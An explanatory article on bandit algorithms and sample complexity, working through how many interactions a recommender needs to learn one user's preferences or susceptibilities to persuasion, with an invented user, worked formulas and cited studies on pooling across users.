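# How much data a recommender needs to learn one person's susceptibilities

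## What would a recommender have to learn about one person?

A recommender system is software that selects which items to show a user from a collection too large to look through. It might choose the next video in a feed, the articles on a news page, or the products under a search box. Most adjust to each user by recording what that user does. A person who always finishes cooking videos soon gets more of them, which is harmless and often welcome. The same record could in principle also show which kinds of pressure work on that person. How many responses that would take is a statistical question, and answering it requires a few concepts from the theory of learning by trial.

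### One user of a video feed

Dana, an invented user, opens a short-video app for the first time. The app can show her clips of cooking, football or magic tricks. It shows her one clip, and she either watches to the end or swipes it away. One interaction consists of one choice by the system and one observed response by the user. The response the system tries to collect, here a finished clip, is the reward. If the app shows football and Dana swipes it away, the app learns a little about her response to football but nothing about how she would have responded to a cooking clip.

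A bandit is an algorithm for this situation. It repeatedly picks one of several options, sees only the result of the one it picked, and tries to earn as much reward as possible. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a gambler facing several machines that look identical but pay differently, who can find out which pays best only by playing them. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) points out that many working recommenders consist largely of models that predict clicks or watch time from past records. But those records are incomplete in the same way, because they contain responses only to what the system chose to show.

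The app can therefore use each slot in Dana's feed either to try an option and learn about it (exploration) or to show the option that currently looks best (exploitation). Thompson sampling is a bandit method that mixes the two without a separate rule for choosing between them. It keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option, draws one value at random from each range, and shows the option with the highest draw.

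Suppose the app starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible for each kind of clip. In the first round, the draws are 0.41 for cooking, 0.77 for football and 0.30 for magic, so the app shows football, and Dana swipes. The app keeps two counts for each option, one of successes and one of failures, both starting at 1, and adds each new result to the right count. Its average estimate for an option is the success count divided by the sum of the two counts, so football falls from 1/2 to 1/3. In the second round, cooking has the highest draw, Dana watches to the end, and cooking rises to 2/3. In the third round, magic draws 0.81 and cooking only 0.58, so the app shows magic, although cooking has the better average. The app explored magic because it had no results for it yet, which left a high rate plausible.

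As results accumulate, the ranges narrow and the algorithm gradually stops running pointless experiments. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The algorithm has tried the first a thousand times with 600 successes, the second a thousand times with 400, and the third only five times with two. Thompson sampling would now pick the first about 82% of the time, the second practically never, and the third, which has barely been tested, about 18% of the time. A "greedy" algorithm, which always picks the option with the best average, would stay with the first and probably never test whether the third was better. After the second round, a greedy app would have kept showing Dana cooking for as long as cooking's average stayed above one half, regardless of what she thinks of magic.

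Researchers usually measure the effect of this trial and error by regret, which is the total reward lost over all interactions compared with always choosing the best option for that user. If Dana would finish 60% of cooking clips, 50% of magic clips and 20% of football clips, then showing her magic instead of cooking loses 0.1 of a finished clip on average, and showing her football loses 0.4. After three rounds, one of each, her regret is half a clip. The app cannot compute this number because it does not know her true rates, but theorists can, and they use it to compare algorithms.

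Real feeds have information about the user and the situation as well as a list of options. A contextual bandit receives this information, such as the hour, the device and the last ten clips watched, before each choice. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes the process for a news module on Yahoo's front page. The algorithm receives data about the visitor and the available articles, chooses an article, records whether the visitor clicks on it, and updates its rule for choosing. Tested on a log of more than 33 million events, the method drew 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored context, and the advantage was larger when data was scarcer.

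Context helps least with someone like Dana on her first evening. The cold start is the period in which a system has little or no data on a new user. *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), a survey, separates the strict case, in which a new user has no interactions, from the normal case, in which the user has fewer than some small number. That number has to be found empirically, and *Recommendation Is a Dish Better Served Warm* (2025) looks for the point at which standard models begin to give meaningful results. More exploration would shorten the cold start, but bad clips drive people away. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* that too much exploration harms users and wastes the slots spent on it, though they are discussing new items rather than new users.

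A large share of a real feed still looks like exploration to an outside observer. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) reports on the timelines of 220 TikTok users, covering up to a thousand recommendations each. The researchers labelled every video as exploration or exploitation, and a little over half were exploitation. That share rose later in the timelines, which might mean that the algorithm was learning more about its users. However, the researchers attribute part of the rise to their method, since the earliest videos have little history to match against. The split is also rough because they inferred the labels from what users saw.

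### Interests, susceptibilities and exploits

So far Dana's app has been learning one of her interests, cooking. An interest is a topic or kind of content that a user tends to choose or watch.

A user's susceptibility to a form of influence is how much it changes their behaviour, compared with what they would have done without it. Suppose the app also sells kitchenware and sometimes puts a countdown clock beside an offer. If the clock makes Dana much more likely to buy and makes no difference to her brother, she is susceptible to deadlines and he is not. A single purchase made while the clock is running is weak evidence that Dana is susceptible, because she might have bought anyway.

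Kaptein and Eckles (2010), in *Selecting Effective Means to Any End*, distinguish between adapting ends and adapting means. A music recommender adapts the ends it offers by choosing songs to suit a listener's preferences. Persuasion profiling, as they call it, adapts the means by recording which influence strategies work on which person. They thought such profiles deserved separate attention for two reasons. A system trained while selling books could use what it learned about a customer for a different purpose, and the method generally works worse when the system discloses it. Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues, in *Personalizing persuasive technologies*, describe building a profile from questionnaire scores or from behaviour alone, so the person does not have to fill in a form.

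A bandit can easily switch from choosing ends to choosing means, because the counting and drawing stay the same. Its options can be topics such as cooking, football and magic, or they can be the same pan offered with a countdown clock, with a note that the neighbours have bought one, or with nothing added.

A per-person exploit is a way of influencing someone against their own good that works because it fits that person. (The word comes from computer security and is unrelated to exploitation in the bandit sense.) Imagine that Dana buys things she cannot afford when she is awake after midnight and sees a clock, and that the app comes to save its most expensive offers for those nights. The same offers at the same hour would not tempt her brother. A universal exploit works on most people without any fitting. A fee that appears only on the last page of a checkout is universal if it catches nearly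 everyone, and a company can use it on Dana without knowing anything about her.

A recommender can learn a person's interests or susceptibilities without harming them. A health service that knew how Dana responds to deadlines could use one to get her to book a vaccination she had been putting off. A susceptibility becomes an exploit only if the influence pushes Dana towards an outcome that is bad for her. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a bandit whose reward is sales could arrive at the midnight offers by trial and error. Its reward includes the purchase but not the unpaid bill.

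### How much knowledge is enough?

The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of interactions needed to reach a stated accuracy or performance. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) defines it strictly, as the expected number of trials before an algorithm can name the best option with at most a chosen probability of error. Saying that a system "knows what Dana responds to" can mean something much weaker.

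The weakest reading is that the app does better with Dana than it would by treating her as the average user. If most people like football and Dana has swiped away several football clips, showing her less football is probably an improvement, even if the app can't yet predict what she likes most. Crude estimates are enough if they point in the right direction more often than not.

A stronger reading is that the app chooses well for her most of the time, though it may still be wrong about rare situations or options that hardly differ. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) draws this contrast for contextual bandits: a rule can perform well on average despite poor choices in a few uncommon contexts, while finding the best option in every context may take many more samples.

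Knowing with confidence which option is best takes more data than any other target. The amount needed depends on the gap, the difference in true response between two options for one user. A small gap takes more data to detect, even though the answer then matters less. If Dana finishes 60% of cooking clips and 59% of magic clips, her app would need a very long record to tell them apart with confidence, but choosing the wrong one would lose only one finished clip per hundred shown.

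An algorithm that aims at one of these targets can do worse at another. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compare a trial of treatments for a severe disease with the testing of a face cream. The patients in the trial need the right treatment now, so every bad choice counts. With the cream, only the formula that goes on sale matters, so the testers can try poor ones thoroughly. Bubeck and his co-authors prove that the two aims conflict over long runs. The smaller the regret an algorithm guarantees while it is learning, the larger the error it must risk in its final recommendation, because low regret means rarely trying options that seem inferior, which leaves their value uncertain. They also show that over short or moderate runs, algorithms built for low regret can give the better final recommendation as well.

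A commercial feed is like the disease trial because every clip it shows can earn or lose money. It will probably stop testing once it can choose well, long before it is certain which choice is best. That may be enough to exploit someone, since an exploit only has to work, even if a better one exists. An app could harm Dana with the clock without ever establishing whether clocks or neighbours' purchases influence her more.

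### Why people are hard to learn from

The standard theory assumes that an option's success rate stays fixed and that each trial is independent of the others. Slot machines come close to this. So does a large website that tests two headlines, because it can show one to half its visitors and the other to the rest. Even for such a test, *On the Complexity of A/B Testing* (2014) sets aside any long-term effect of either option on the users before treating the test as a bandit with two options.

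The app cannot split Dana into two copies and show the clock to only one, and it cannot return her to the state she was in before she saw it. It gets a single sequence of responses from her, and she has already been through the earlier ones when she gives each new one.

Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters in a small setting. They showed crowdworkers comics from five series, each in a different genre (two were political, the others about family life, office life and plain gags), and asked them to rate their enjoyment from 1 to 9 after every strip. Some participants saw one of two fixed sequences, which contained each genre equally often but in a different order. If tastes were fixed, the order would not have changed the average scores. For one genre it changed the mean by 0.57 points (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84), in sessions of less than half an hour. Repetition can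 make people tire of a thing, which psychologists call satiation, or warm to it, which they call sensitization.

Half a point on a nine-point scale is a modest shift. The researchers chose comics partly because few people hold strong views about them, and they expected recommendations to have less effect on settled tastes, such as taste in music. The result shows that a trial can change what it measures, though not that a feed reshapes its users in half an hour. The same may be true of influence, since the tenth countdown clock may not affect Dana as the first did. A system has to show Dana clocks to learn how Dana responds to them, but doing so may weaken the response, which could considerably affect how much data the system needs.

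### Two answers

Whether a recommender could find per-person exploits in ordinary use is a matter of dispute, and two answers are worth testing against each other.

One view is that a lack of data holds back exploits tailored to one person. The best argument for it is that a susceptibility is the difference between what a person did under some influence and what they would have done without it, and the system can record only one of these. It has to estimate the difference from noisy responses, given at different times by someone who is changing. By the time the estimate is good enough to act on, it may be out of date, whereas a universal exploit would have been available from the start.

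One view is that a recommender can learn a person's susceptibilities within days of use. The best reason to think so is that the system already has the responses of all its other users, so it may only have to work out which known pattern a newcomer resembles. A heavy user of a fast feed supplies evidence for that all day. The system can also test a good guess and keep whatever works.

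## How many interactions does it take with one person's data alone?

Both answers depend on how fast evidence about one person builds up. In the simplest case, an app has two options, one user and no data from anyone else, and a short calculation gives the number of interactions it needs.

### The cost of comparing two options

Suppose Dana's app shows her n clips of each of two kinds. In the long run she would finish a fraction p1 of the first kind and p2 of the second, and the app has to find out which fraction is higher. Each clip counts as 1 if she finishes it and 0 if she swipes, so a single result has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the fraction for that kind. Averaging n results divides the variance by n. The difference between the two observed averages therefore has a variance of [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n around the true gap.

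The app gets the ranking wrong when chance pushes the observed difference to the wrong side of zero. With enough results the scatter follows a normal curve, and a normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time. So the ranking is right with 95% probability when the gap equals 1.645 standard deviations. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of trials that each option needs:

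n = 2.7 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / gap²

The factor 2.7 is 1.645 squared, and it depends only on the confidence required. It doubles for 99% confidence and drops to about 0.45 for 75%, which takes only a sixth of the data. The bracket measures noise. Each of its two terms peaks at 0.25, for an option that succeeds half the time, and shrinks towards zero for one that almost always or almost never succeeds. The gap is squared because the standard deviation of an average falls only with the square root of the number of trials. To detect a gap half as large, the app has to halve the standard deviation, which takes four times as many trials.

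How long this takes depends on how often the person uses the system. The 347 TikTok users who donated their data for *Leveraging Rights of Data Subjects for Social Media Analysis* (2023) viewed a median of 90 videos a day. The research organisation Revealing Reality found that the children it studied went through more than 700 TikTok videos a day, spending under five seconds on each. Viewing 500 a day is therefore heavy but not extreme use. An app that can reach its user only through notifications might get five responses a day.

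| Success rates | Trials per option | Total | At 500 a day | At 90 a day | At 5 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 31 | 62 | under a day | under a day | 12 days |
| 25% and 30% | 430 | 860 | about 2 days | about 10 days | about half a year |
| 5% and 6% | 2,800 | 5,600 | about 11 days | about 2 months | about 3 years |

In the last two rows, the better option has the same relative advantage, a fifth, but the rarer response takes more than six times as much data. A feed that records whether someone finishes a clip can therefore learn their preferences much faster than a shop that records whether they buy, even if the preferences are equally strong.

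These times assume that every interaction is with a clip of one of the two kinds. In a real feed most clips are of neither kind, and if only one clip in ten is relevant, the 11 days become nearly four months. The formula also treats Dana's rates as fixed, which is a poor assumption over three years.

The formula also underestimates how many interactions the app needs. To choose n in advance, the app would have to know the gap, which is what it is trying to measure. It therefore has to keep checking whether it has seen enough, and each check is another chance for a lucky streak to mislead it. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that if the responses are normally distributed with variance σ², an algorithm that keeps its error probability below δ for every possible gap needs an average of at least 8σ²/gap² × ln(1/(2.4δ)) interactions. For 30% against 50% at 95% confidence, that minimum is just under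 100, compared with 62 from the formula.

Prior knowledge reduces the number of interactions needed. If the app already knew that one rate was 30% and the other 50%, and only had to find out which was which, a sequential test that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s would need roughly 35 interactions on average. But the app could hardly know those two rates for Dana unless it had learned them from other users.

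### Many options

A feed has far more than two things to show. Researchers call the task of finding the best one best-arm identification, an "arm" being an option. Its cost is roughly proportional to a sum with one term for each option:

H = Σ 1/gap²

Here the gap of an inferior option is its distance from the best one, and the gap of the best option is its distance from the runner-up. Clearly bad options take few interactions because an algorithm can drop them early, so most of the data goes to separating the close rivals. The sum is only a rough estimate. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier, 2016) characterises the required number of interactions exactly, and the result does not reduce to a simple sum of this kind.

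Dana's rates are 60% for cooking, 50% for magic and 20% for football. Kaufmann and colleagues prove a lower bound for any number of options, and at these rates it means a recommender needs at least about 215 interactions to identify cooking as the highest with 95% confidence. Football accounts for only about six of them. If cooking is at 60% and nineteen other kinds of clip are at 50%, the minimum rises to about 2,100 interactions, which is four days of heavy use or 14 months of notifications.

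Some recent systems learn about each person from that person's data alone. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) describes UserAlign, a method that starts from scratch with every user and uses best-arm identification to choose a language model's response for that user from a fixed pool. This is practical for a small pool, but it would be impractical for a catalogue of a million clips if the app had to test each clip separately.

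### Features in place of options

A recommender can learn from fewer interactions if it assumes that options resemble each other. In a linear contextual bandit, the system describes every option in its context by d numbers, called features. A clip's features might be its length, its loudness and how much sport it contains. The user has d unknown weights, one for each feature, and the expected response is the sum of each feature times its weight. When Dana swipes away a loud football clip, the app also revises its estimate for loud cooking clips.

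*Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2008) explains why this helps. If the options are unrelated, regret has to grow in proportion to their number, whereas similar products in a shop can be expected to sell similarly, and an algorithm can use that. The linear structure also changes which trials are worthwhile. In an ordinary bandit problem, there is no reason to keep trying an option once it is clearly inferior, but *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2014) points out that in the linear case even a poor option can provide information about the weights, and so help to separate the good ones.

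An old theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which *Minimax Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2021) uses, quantifies the saving. If the app splits n trials evenly among K unrelated options, each gets n/K trials, so each estimate has variance σ²K/n. With d features and the best possible choice of test clips, the variance of the prediction is at most σ²d/n for every clip in the catalogue, including those Dana has never seen. This bound grows with the number of features instead of the number of options. The app needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different test clips, or 21 for six features.

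If a recommender describes a user with six features and has seen her 100 times, the standard error of any prediction is at most about 12 percentage points. That is good enough to tell what she loves from what she can't stand. With 50 features, the error could be as much as 35 points, which is close to useless, and getting it back to 12 would take over 800 interactions. A more detailed description needs more data, but a coarse one may leave out the trait that matters. These figures also assume that a weighted sum of the features is a fair description of how the user responds.

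### What regret bounds say about the first hundred interactions

Much of the theory of bandits concerns regret instead of confidence in a ranking, and its best-known result is a lower bound that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985. It applies to algorithms that eventually do well on every problem, in the sense that their regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of interactions T. As *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) puts the result, such an algorithm must in the long run try each inferior option at least ln(T)/KL times. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell that option from the best one. For small gaps it is close to gap²/(2σ²), so the 1/gap² law is at work here too. Multiplying the trials of each option by its gap gives the bound on regret:

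R(T) ≥ ln(T) × Σ gap/KL, as T becomes very large

The formula gives nonsense for Dana after 100 interactions. It puts the number of magic-clip trials alone at 226 and the regret at 28 finished clips, though picking clips at random would lose only about 17. The theorem is correct, but it describes the limit as the number of interactions grows, and 100 is far too few for the formula to be accurate.

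In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) show how long it can take to reach the limit. They simulated Thompson sampling on six options with success rates from 5% down to 0.5%, averaging over 500 runs. Regret grew almost linearly at first, and it stayed below the supposed lower bound unless the run was extremely long. They distinguish an early phase in which the algorithm tries all options about equally, a transition in which differences become visible, and a final phase in which it only confirms earlier results. Regret grows logarithmically in the final phase, which they say may often be out of reach in applications.

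Linear bandits have a corresponding guarantee from above. In *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), the standard bound on regret has this form, up to logarithms and a constant C:

R(T) ≤ C × d × √T

The guaranteed maximum regret per interaction therefore falls as 1/√T and doubles when the number of features doubles. The bound holds for every T, but it is uninformative for a user seen only 100 times. With six features, yes-or-no responses, 95% confidence and the bound's other constants set to 1, the full formula limits the loss to about 570 finished clips, which is more than the 100 clips shown. The limit doesn't drop below one lost clip per clip shown until about 16,500 interactions, a month of heavy use. Real algorithms do far better, but the proof has to cover the worst case.

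The most that theory can rule out is also modest. Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2025), in *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids*, prove that for any algorithm there is some user on whom it loses at least this much:

R(T) ≥ min(σd√T/16, BT/4)

B is the advantage of the user's best option over a middling one. The second term is smaller while T is low, and it grows linearly with T. With about 50 features and an advantage of 20 percentage points, it stays smaller for nearly 1,000 interactions. After 100 interactions, the bound implies that the app will have lost at least five finished clips per user for some users, compared with the 20 it would lose by always showing them something middling. An app could therefore have recovered most of the possible benefit by then, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it has recovered any.

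An algorithm that ranks well in the long run can perform poorly early on. Hao, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *Adaptive Exploration in Linear Contextual Bandit*, note that the existing algorithms with the best long-run regret for this problem had extra regret that dominated in every practically interesting range. This extra regret becomes negligible in the limit, but it affects a new user's first interactions.

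A few results do address short runs. One, proved by Garivier and colleagues, applies to any algorithm that picks the best option at least as often as chance would on every problem. If two options have rates of 5% and 6%, such an algorithm must, on average, choose the worse one in at least 17 of its first 50 interactions. If the rates are 30% and 50%, the result gives no minimum for runs longer than six interactions.

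For the first 50 interactions, the formula for two options is more informative than any of these bounds. With 25 trials of each, the app would correctly rank two options with rates of 30% and 50% about 93% of the time. That falls to about 65% for rates of 25% and 30%, and to about 56% for 5% and 6%, which is barely better than chance. From one person's data alone, the app can learn strong preferences within an evening, but finer differences can take weeks or years.

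### How features made bandits usable on a news page

Li and colleagues faced a severe version of this problem at Yahoo in 2009. The pool of articles changed by the hour, and many visitors had no history at all. A separate bandit for each visitor would not have worked, because most articles would have been gone before it learned anything.

Their algorithm, LinUCB, keeps a set of weights for each article. When a visitor arrives, it uses the weights to predict how likely the visitor is to click on each article, adds a bonus that is larger where the prediction is less certain, and shows the article with the highest total. The bonus makes the algorithm explore, because it raises the totals of articles with little data and shrinks as data comes in. An estimate plus such a margin is called an upper confidence bound, an idea that goes back to Lai and Robbins.

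Most of the saving came from compressing the description of each visitor. The researchers started with more than 1,000 facts about each person, including sex, age group, location and about 1,000 categories of past behaviour on Yahoo's sites, and reduced them to six numbers. Five measured how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of readers, and the sixth was a constant. LinUCB therefore had to learn six weights for each article instead of a thousand.

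The researchers also tried a version that shared some weights across all articles, so that a click on one could improve the predictions for another. With the full data, this version increased clicks by 8.4%, compared with 12.5% for the version with separate weights for each article. When the algorithms learned from only 1% of the data, the version with shared weights gained 20.1% and the one with separate weights gained 12%.

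LinUCB was fast because it learned hardly anything about individuals. It learned weights for each article from the clicks of everyone who saw it. A visitor's own past entered only through the six numbers, and about 85% of visitors mostly matched a single group. A plain bandit run separately within each of the five groups gained 11.6% on the full data, almost as much as LinUCB.

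## How much does pooling data across users save?

LinUCB learned almost entirely from other people's clicks, while a bandit that starts from scratch with Dana ignores millions of other people's responses. A hierarchical bandit uses both her responses and theirs. It treats each user's true response rates as draws from a population distribution, learns that distribution from all its users, and adjusts for each user's own record. Using other people's data to improve the estimates for one person is called pooling, and how much data it saves depends mainly on how much people differ.

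### A model of a population

Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Bandits*, build such a population from three layers of normal distributions. For cooking clips, the layers are:

- The population has an average rate μ, which the app has to learn.
- Each user has a true rate θ. These rates scatter around μ with standard deviation s, the between-person spread.
- Each response scatters around that user's θ with standard deviation σ, the response noise.

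Suppose people finish half of all cooking clips on average and s is 0.10, so about two thirds of users have true rates between 40% and 60%. For a yes-or-no response at a rate of 50%, the noise σ is 0.5, five times the spread. Such responses don't follow a normal curve, but the researchers' algorithm also did well in a test with yes-or-no rewards.

The HierTS algorithm is Thompson sampling with an extra draw. When Dana opens the app, HierTS draws a plausible population average for each option from its current probability distribution for that average. It combines the draw with Dana's results to get a range of plausible values for her rate, then chooses as ordinary Thompson sampling would. Her response updates both her record and the population distribution. She has no record when HierTS chooses her first clip, so that choice depends only on the population distribution.

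When HierTS updates its estimate of μ, each user counts as one noisy measurement with a variance of s² + σ²/n after n responses. More responses shrink only the second term, because even a perfectly known user is one draw from the population. With s = 0.10 and σ = 0.5, a thousand responses from a single user give the population average with a standard error of 10 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for one response from each of a thousand users. A large platform can therefore learn the population average from very few responses per user.

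### What the population average is worth

Once the app knows μ, it has two estimates of Dana's rate for cooking: the population average and the average of her own n responses. Bayes' rule weights each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The population average has a precision of 1/s², since s is how far a typical user lies from it. Dana's own average has a precision of n/σ². The weight on her own data is therefore

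w = (n/σ²) / (n/σ² + 1/s²) = n / (n + σ²/s²)

and the population average gets the remaining 1 − w. The ratio σ²/s² is the number of personal observations that the population average is worth. With σ = 0.5, that is 25 observations when s is 0.10, and 625 when s is 0.02.

Dana finishes 18 of her first 25 cooking clips, or 72%, while the population average is 50%. If s, the standard deviation of users' true finishing rates, is 0.10, the app gives the two figures equal weight and estimates her true rate at 61%. If s is 0.02, it estimates just under 51%, because luck is a far more likely explanation for her 72% than a true rate so far from the average.

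Pooling thus saves the app a fixed number of observations for each option. With twenty kinds of clip and a spread of 0.10, it saves 25 observations per kind, or 500 interactions in total, which is about one day of heavy use at the 500 clips a day assumed earlier. With a spread of 0.02, it saves 12,500 interactions, or 25 days. Once the app has several thousand responses from Dana about cooking, the 25 observations saved at a spread of 0.10 would make little difference to its estimate for cooking.

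Pooling saves the most data when people differ least. If everyone responds almost identically, the population average predicts Dana's responses very well, but there is also little to personalise.

In this simple model, pooling cannot speed up learning which of two equally popular options Dana prefers. If the app has shown her each option equally often, pooling pulls both of her averages towards the same number by the same proportion, so whichever was ahead stays ahead. The app can learn from other users that few people like magic, but to learn whether Dana prefers cooking to an equally popular alternative, it still needs her own responses, and the number it needs still follows the 1/gap² law.

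### The prize for choosing well

How much would the app gain by knowing which of two equally popular options suits each user better? If a user's rates for the two options are independent draws from the population, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × s. The average size of a normal variable, ignoring its sign, is 0.80 standard deviations, and the better option lies half the difference above the midpoint. An app that always picked the better option for each user would therefore gain, over one that showed everybody the same thing,

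prize = ½ × 0.80 × √2 × s ≈ 0.56s

With a spread of 0.10, full knowledge is worth 5.6 extra finished clips per hundred shown.

The app can collect part of the prize with partial knowledge. After n observations of each option, its estimates vary less from user to user than the true rates do, because it has pulled them towards μ. Their standard deviation across users is √w × s instead of s. If the model is right, users whom the app puts at 61% really do average 61%, so choosing the higher estimate earns what it appears to earn:

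gain = 0.56s × √(n / (n + σ²/s²))

| | Spread 0.10 | Spread 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the population average, in observations | 25 | 625 |
| Prize with full knowledge, per 100 choices | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Gain after 1 observation of each option | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| Gain after 10 of each | 3.0 | 0.14 |
| Gain after 25 of each | 4.0 | 0.22 |
| Gain after 100 of each | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| Observations of each needed for half the prize | about 8 | about 210 |
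| Observations of each needed to choose correctly for 95% of users | about 1,000 | about 25,000 |

Small individual differences take a lot of data to learn, and learning them brings little gain. When the spread is five times smaller, the app needs 25 times as much data to achieve the same fraction of the possible gain, which is itself only a fifth as large. Early on, both effects reduce what the app gains from the same few observations, making it almost 25 times smaller.

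The table also shows that a system can get much of the prize long before it can reliably choose the right option for each user. With a spread of 0.10, it gets half the prize after about 17 interactions in total. A heavy user generates that many in under an hour, and an app that sends five notifications a day reaches that number in half a week. Choosing correctly for 95% of users takes about 2,000 interactions. After 25 observations of each option, the app still chooses wrongly for one user in four, but it gets 71% of the prize because most of its mistakes involve users with a small gap between the options.

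Personalization helps less if one option is more popular than the other, because showing everyone the favourite already provides most of the benefit. With a spread of 0.10 and a lead of 10 points, knowing each user's better option adds 2 clips per hundred, and with a lead of 20 points it adds half a clip. Personalization helps more when there are more options. Among ten equally popular kinds of clip, the best one for a given user is on average 15 points above the population average, and ten observations of each kind are enough to gain 8 of those points.

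These gains are for an app that tests its options equally often and then settles on one. A bandit algorithm would do somewhat better because it gets some of the benefit while it is still testing. But both formulas assume that Dana's tastes don't change.

### How the cost divides between population and person

Hong and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret of HierTS, averaged over the users it might meet. For m users with n interactions each (n now counts all of a user's interactions, not just those with one option) and K options, it is

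R(m, n) ≤ √(2Kmn × (c₁m + c₂) × ln(mn)) + a constant

Here c₁ reflects the spread between people, and c₂ reflects the app's initial uncertainty about the population. Both grow only logarithmically with the amount of data. Multiplying out the bracket splits the total loss into about √(c₂mn) from learning the population and about m√(c₁n) from learning the individuals.

The bound per user has two parts. The part from learning about the population shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of users, while the part from learning about the individual stays at √(c₁n) however many other users there are. For example, with two options, a spread of 0.10, noise of 0.5, 100 interactions per user and an initial uncertainty of 50 points about each population average, the population part is 86% as large as the individual part when there are ten users. It falls to 12% with a thousand users and 0.5% with a million.

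The individual part remains because the model draws users independently. Even an app that knew the population perfectly could learn how Dana differs from the average only by watching her, not her brother.

Like the guarantees for a single user, this bound is far too loose to show how large the loss is. In the example with a million users, it allows a loss of about 45 finished clips per user over 100 interactions. An app that knew the population averages and showed everyone the more popular option would lose at most 5.6, without learning anything about individual users.

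The researchers also give no matching lower bound, so the theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm that does it with less regret. The only lower bound of this kind they knew of dates from 1987, grows far more slowly with n than the theorem's bound, and applies to bandits without a shared population. They also compared HierTS with two other versions of Thompson sampling in a small simulation, with ten users, 200 interactions each and a spread of 0.10. HierTS had lower regret than a version that ignored the connection between users. It came close to a version that knew the population average from the start when the initial uncertainty about the population was moderate, but fell further behind when that uncertainty was larger.

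Recent lower bounds cover a neighbouring problem, in which an algorithm picks an option in each of several tasks at once. *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2025) proves that, with m tasks of K options each, total regret over T rounds must grow at least in proportion to m√(KT). *On the Power of Adaptivity for ε-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2026) shows similarly that finding nearly optimal choices, for a fixed accuracy per task, does not take fewer rounds as the number of tasks rises. Both results agree with the m√n growth in Hong and colleagues' bound, but neither assumes that the tasks are drawn from a shared population, so they don't settle how much regret a hierarchical bandit must incur.

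### How many users does it take to learn the population?

A new service has no data from past users, so it must learn about the population from its first users. *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* (Basu, 2021) studies the case in which users arrive one after another. A prior is the range of beliefs that an algorithm starts with, and learning one from earlier tasks is a form of meta-learning. An older method drew one guess about the population at the start of each user's session and kept it throughout, so a bad guess made the whole session worse. Basu's algorithm, AdaTS, averages over the full range of plausible populations instead.

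For m users with n interactions each, the proven bound on the extra regret from not knowing the population is on the order of √m × n² for the older method and √(mn) for AdaTS. With a million users and 100 interactions each, ignoring constants, that is 10 per user for the older method and 0.01 for AdaTS. In a simulation with two options and only 20 users, AdaTS did about as well as an algorithm that knew the population average in advance, and had about 30% less regret than the older method.

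The average across users is easier to estimate than the spread s, which both AdaTS and the theory of HierTS take as known. An app that guesses s too low will assume Dana is more like other users than she is, and one that guesses too high will make too little use of their data. To estimate s, the app has to separate real differences between people from noise. With ten responses per user and a true spread of 0.10, users' observed averages have a variance of 0.035, of which only 0.01 reflects real differences. About 2,500 users are then enough to estimate s² with a standard error of 10%. For a spread of 0.02, it takes roughly 800,000 users. A big platform could have enough users for either estimate, but a start-up could only have enough for the first.

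Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Empirical Bayesian Multi-Bandit Learning*, estimate the spread from the data as the bandit runs, along with the correlations between a user's responses. They report lower regret than existing methods on simulated and real data. They designed one test setting to mimic a cold start, with some users contributing far less data than others.

Correlations between tastes let pooled data help the app learn how Dana differs from the average user. If other users' data show that people who like cooking more than average also tend to like gardening more than average, one finished cooking clip raises the app's estimate of Dana's rate for gardening. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) simulated six options in two groups of three, with strong correlations within each group and only ten interactions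 per user. An algorithm that learned the averages but not the correlations levelled off well below the best attainable performance. One that learned both from 5,000 earlier users came close to it.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that an app can learn correlations from two randomly chosen options per user, provided that the number of users grows with the fourth power of the number of options. Doubling the options then multiplies the required users by 16. If the app already has the correlations and needs only the averages, doubling the options multiplies the required users by four. The app can't use this method for a large catalogue unless it first groups the clips or describes them by features.

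### Partial pooling with few users and little data

Phone apps that encourage exercise work at a much smaller scale. They reach each person only a few times a day, and a study may have a few dozen participants. Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020) compared three ways of learning when to suggest a short walk. The person-specific method ran a separate bandit for each user, and the fully pooled method ran one bandit for everybody. Their own method, IntelligentPooling, gave each user a population value plus a personal deviation, as in the hierarchical model, and regularly used the data to re-estimate how large these deviations tend to be.

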